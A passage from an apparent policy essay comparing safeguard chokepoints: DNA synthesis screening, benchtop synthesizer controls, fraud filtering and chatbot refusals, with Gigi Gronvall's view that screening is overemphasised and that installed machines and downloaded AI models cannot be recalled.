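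A society can rely more on a chokepoint when there are fewer ways around it. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins considers screening one necessary measure among many, but thinks the new policy concentrates too much on synthetic DNA because scientists have many other ways to modify genetic material. Gronvall would put more resources into vaccines and hospital preparedness, which also help against natural pandemics. The Institute for Progress is more confident about the chokepoint, but its view covers only the present.

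For now, most of the effort should probably go into screening and preparedness, with narrow refusals kept for the biological topics where a mistake could be catastrophic. For fraud, more effort should go into payments and very little into filtering polite messages. Computer security has no equivalent of the DNA supplier, so protection has to depend heavily on repairing flaws quickly.

Chokepoints can also move. Benchtop synthesizers let laboratories make DNA themselves, so the new American policy requires new machines to block any job that a verified screener has not authorised, much as a chatbot refuses some requests. Gronvall points out that this requirement doesn't apply to machines already in laboratories. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy those back or replace them, which isn't possible with AI models that people have already downloaded.
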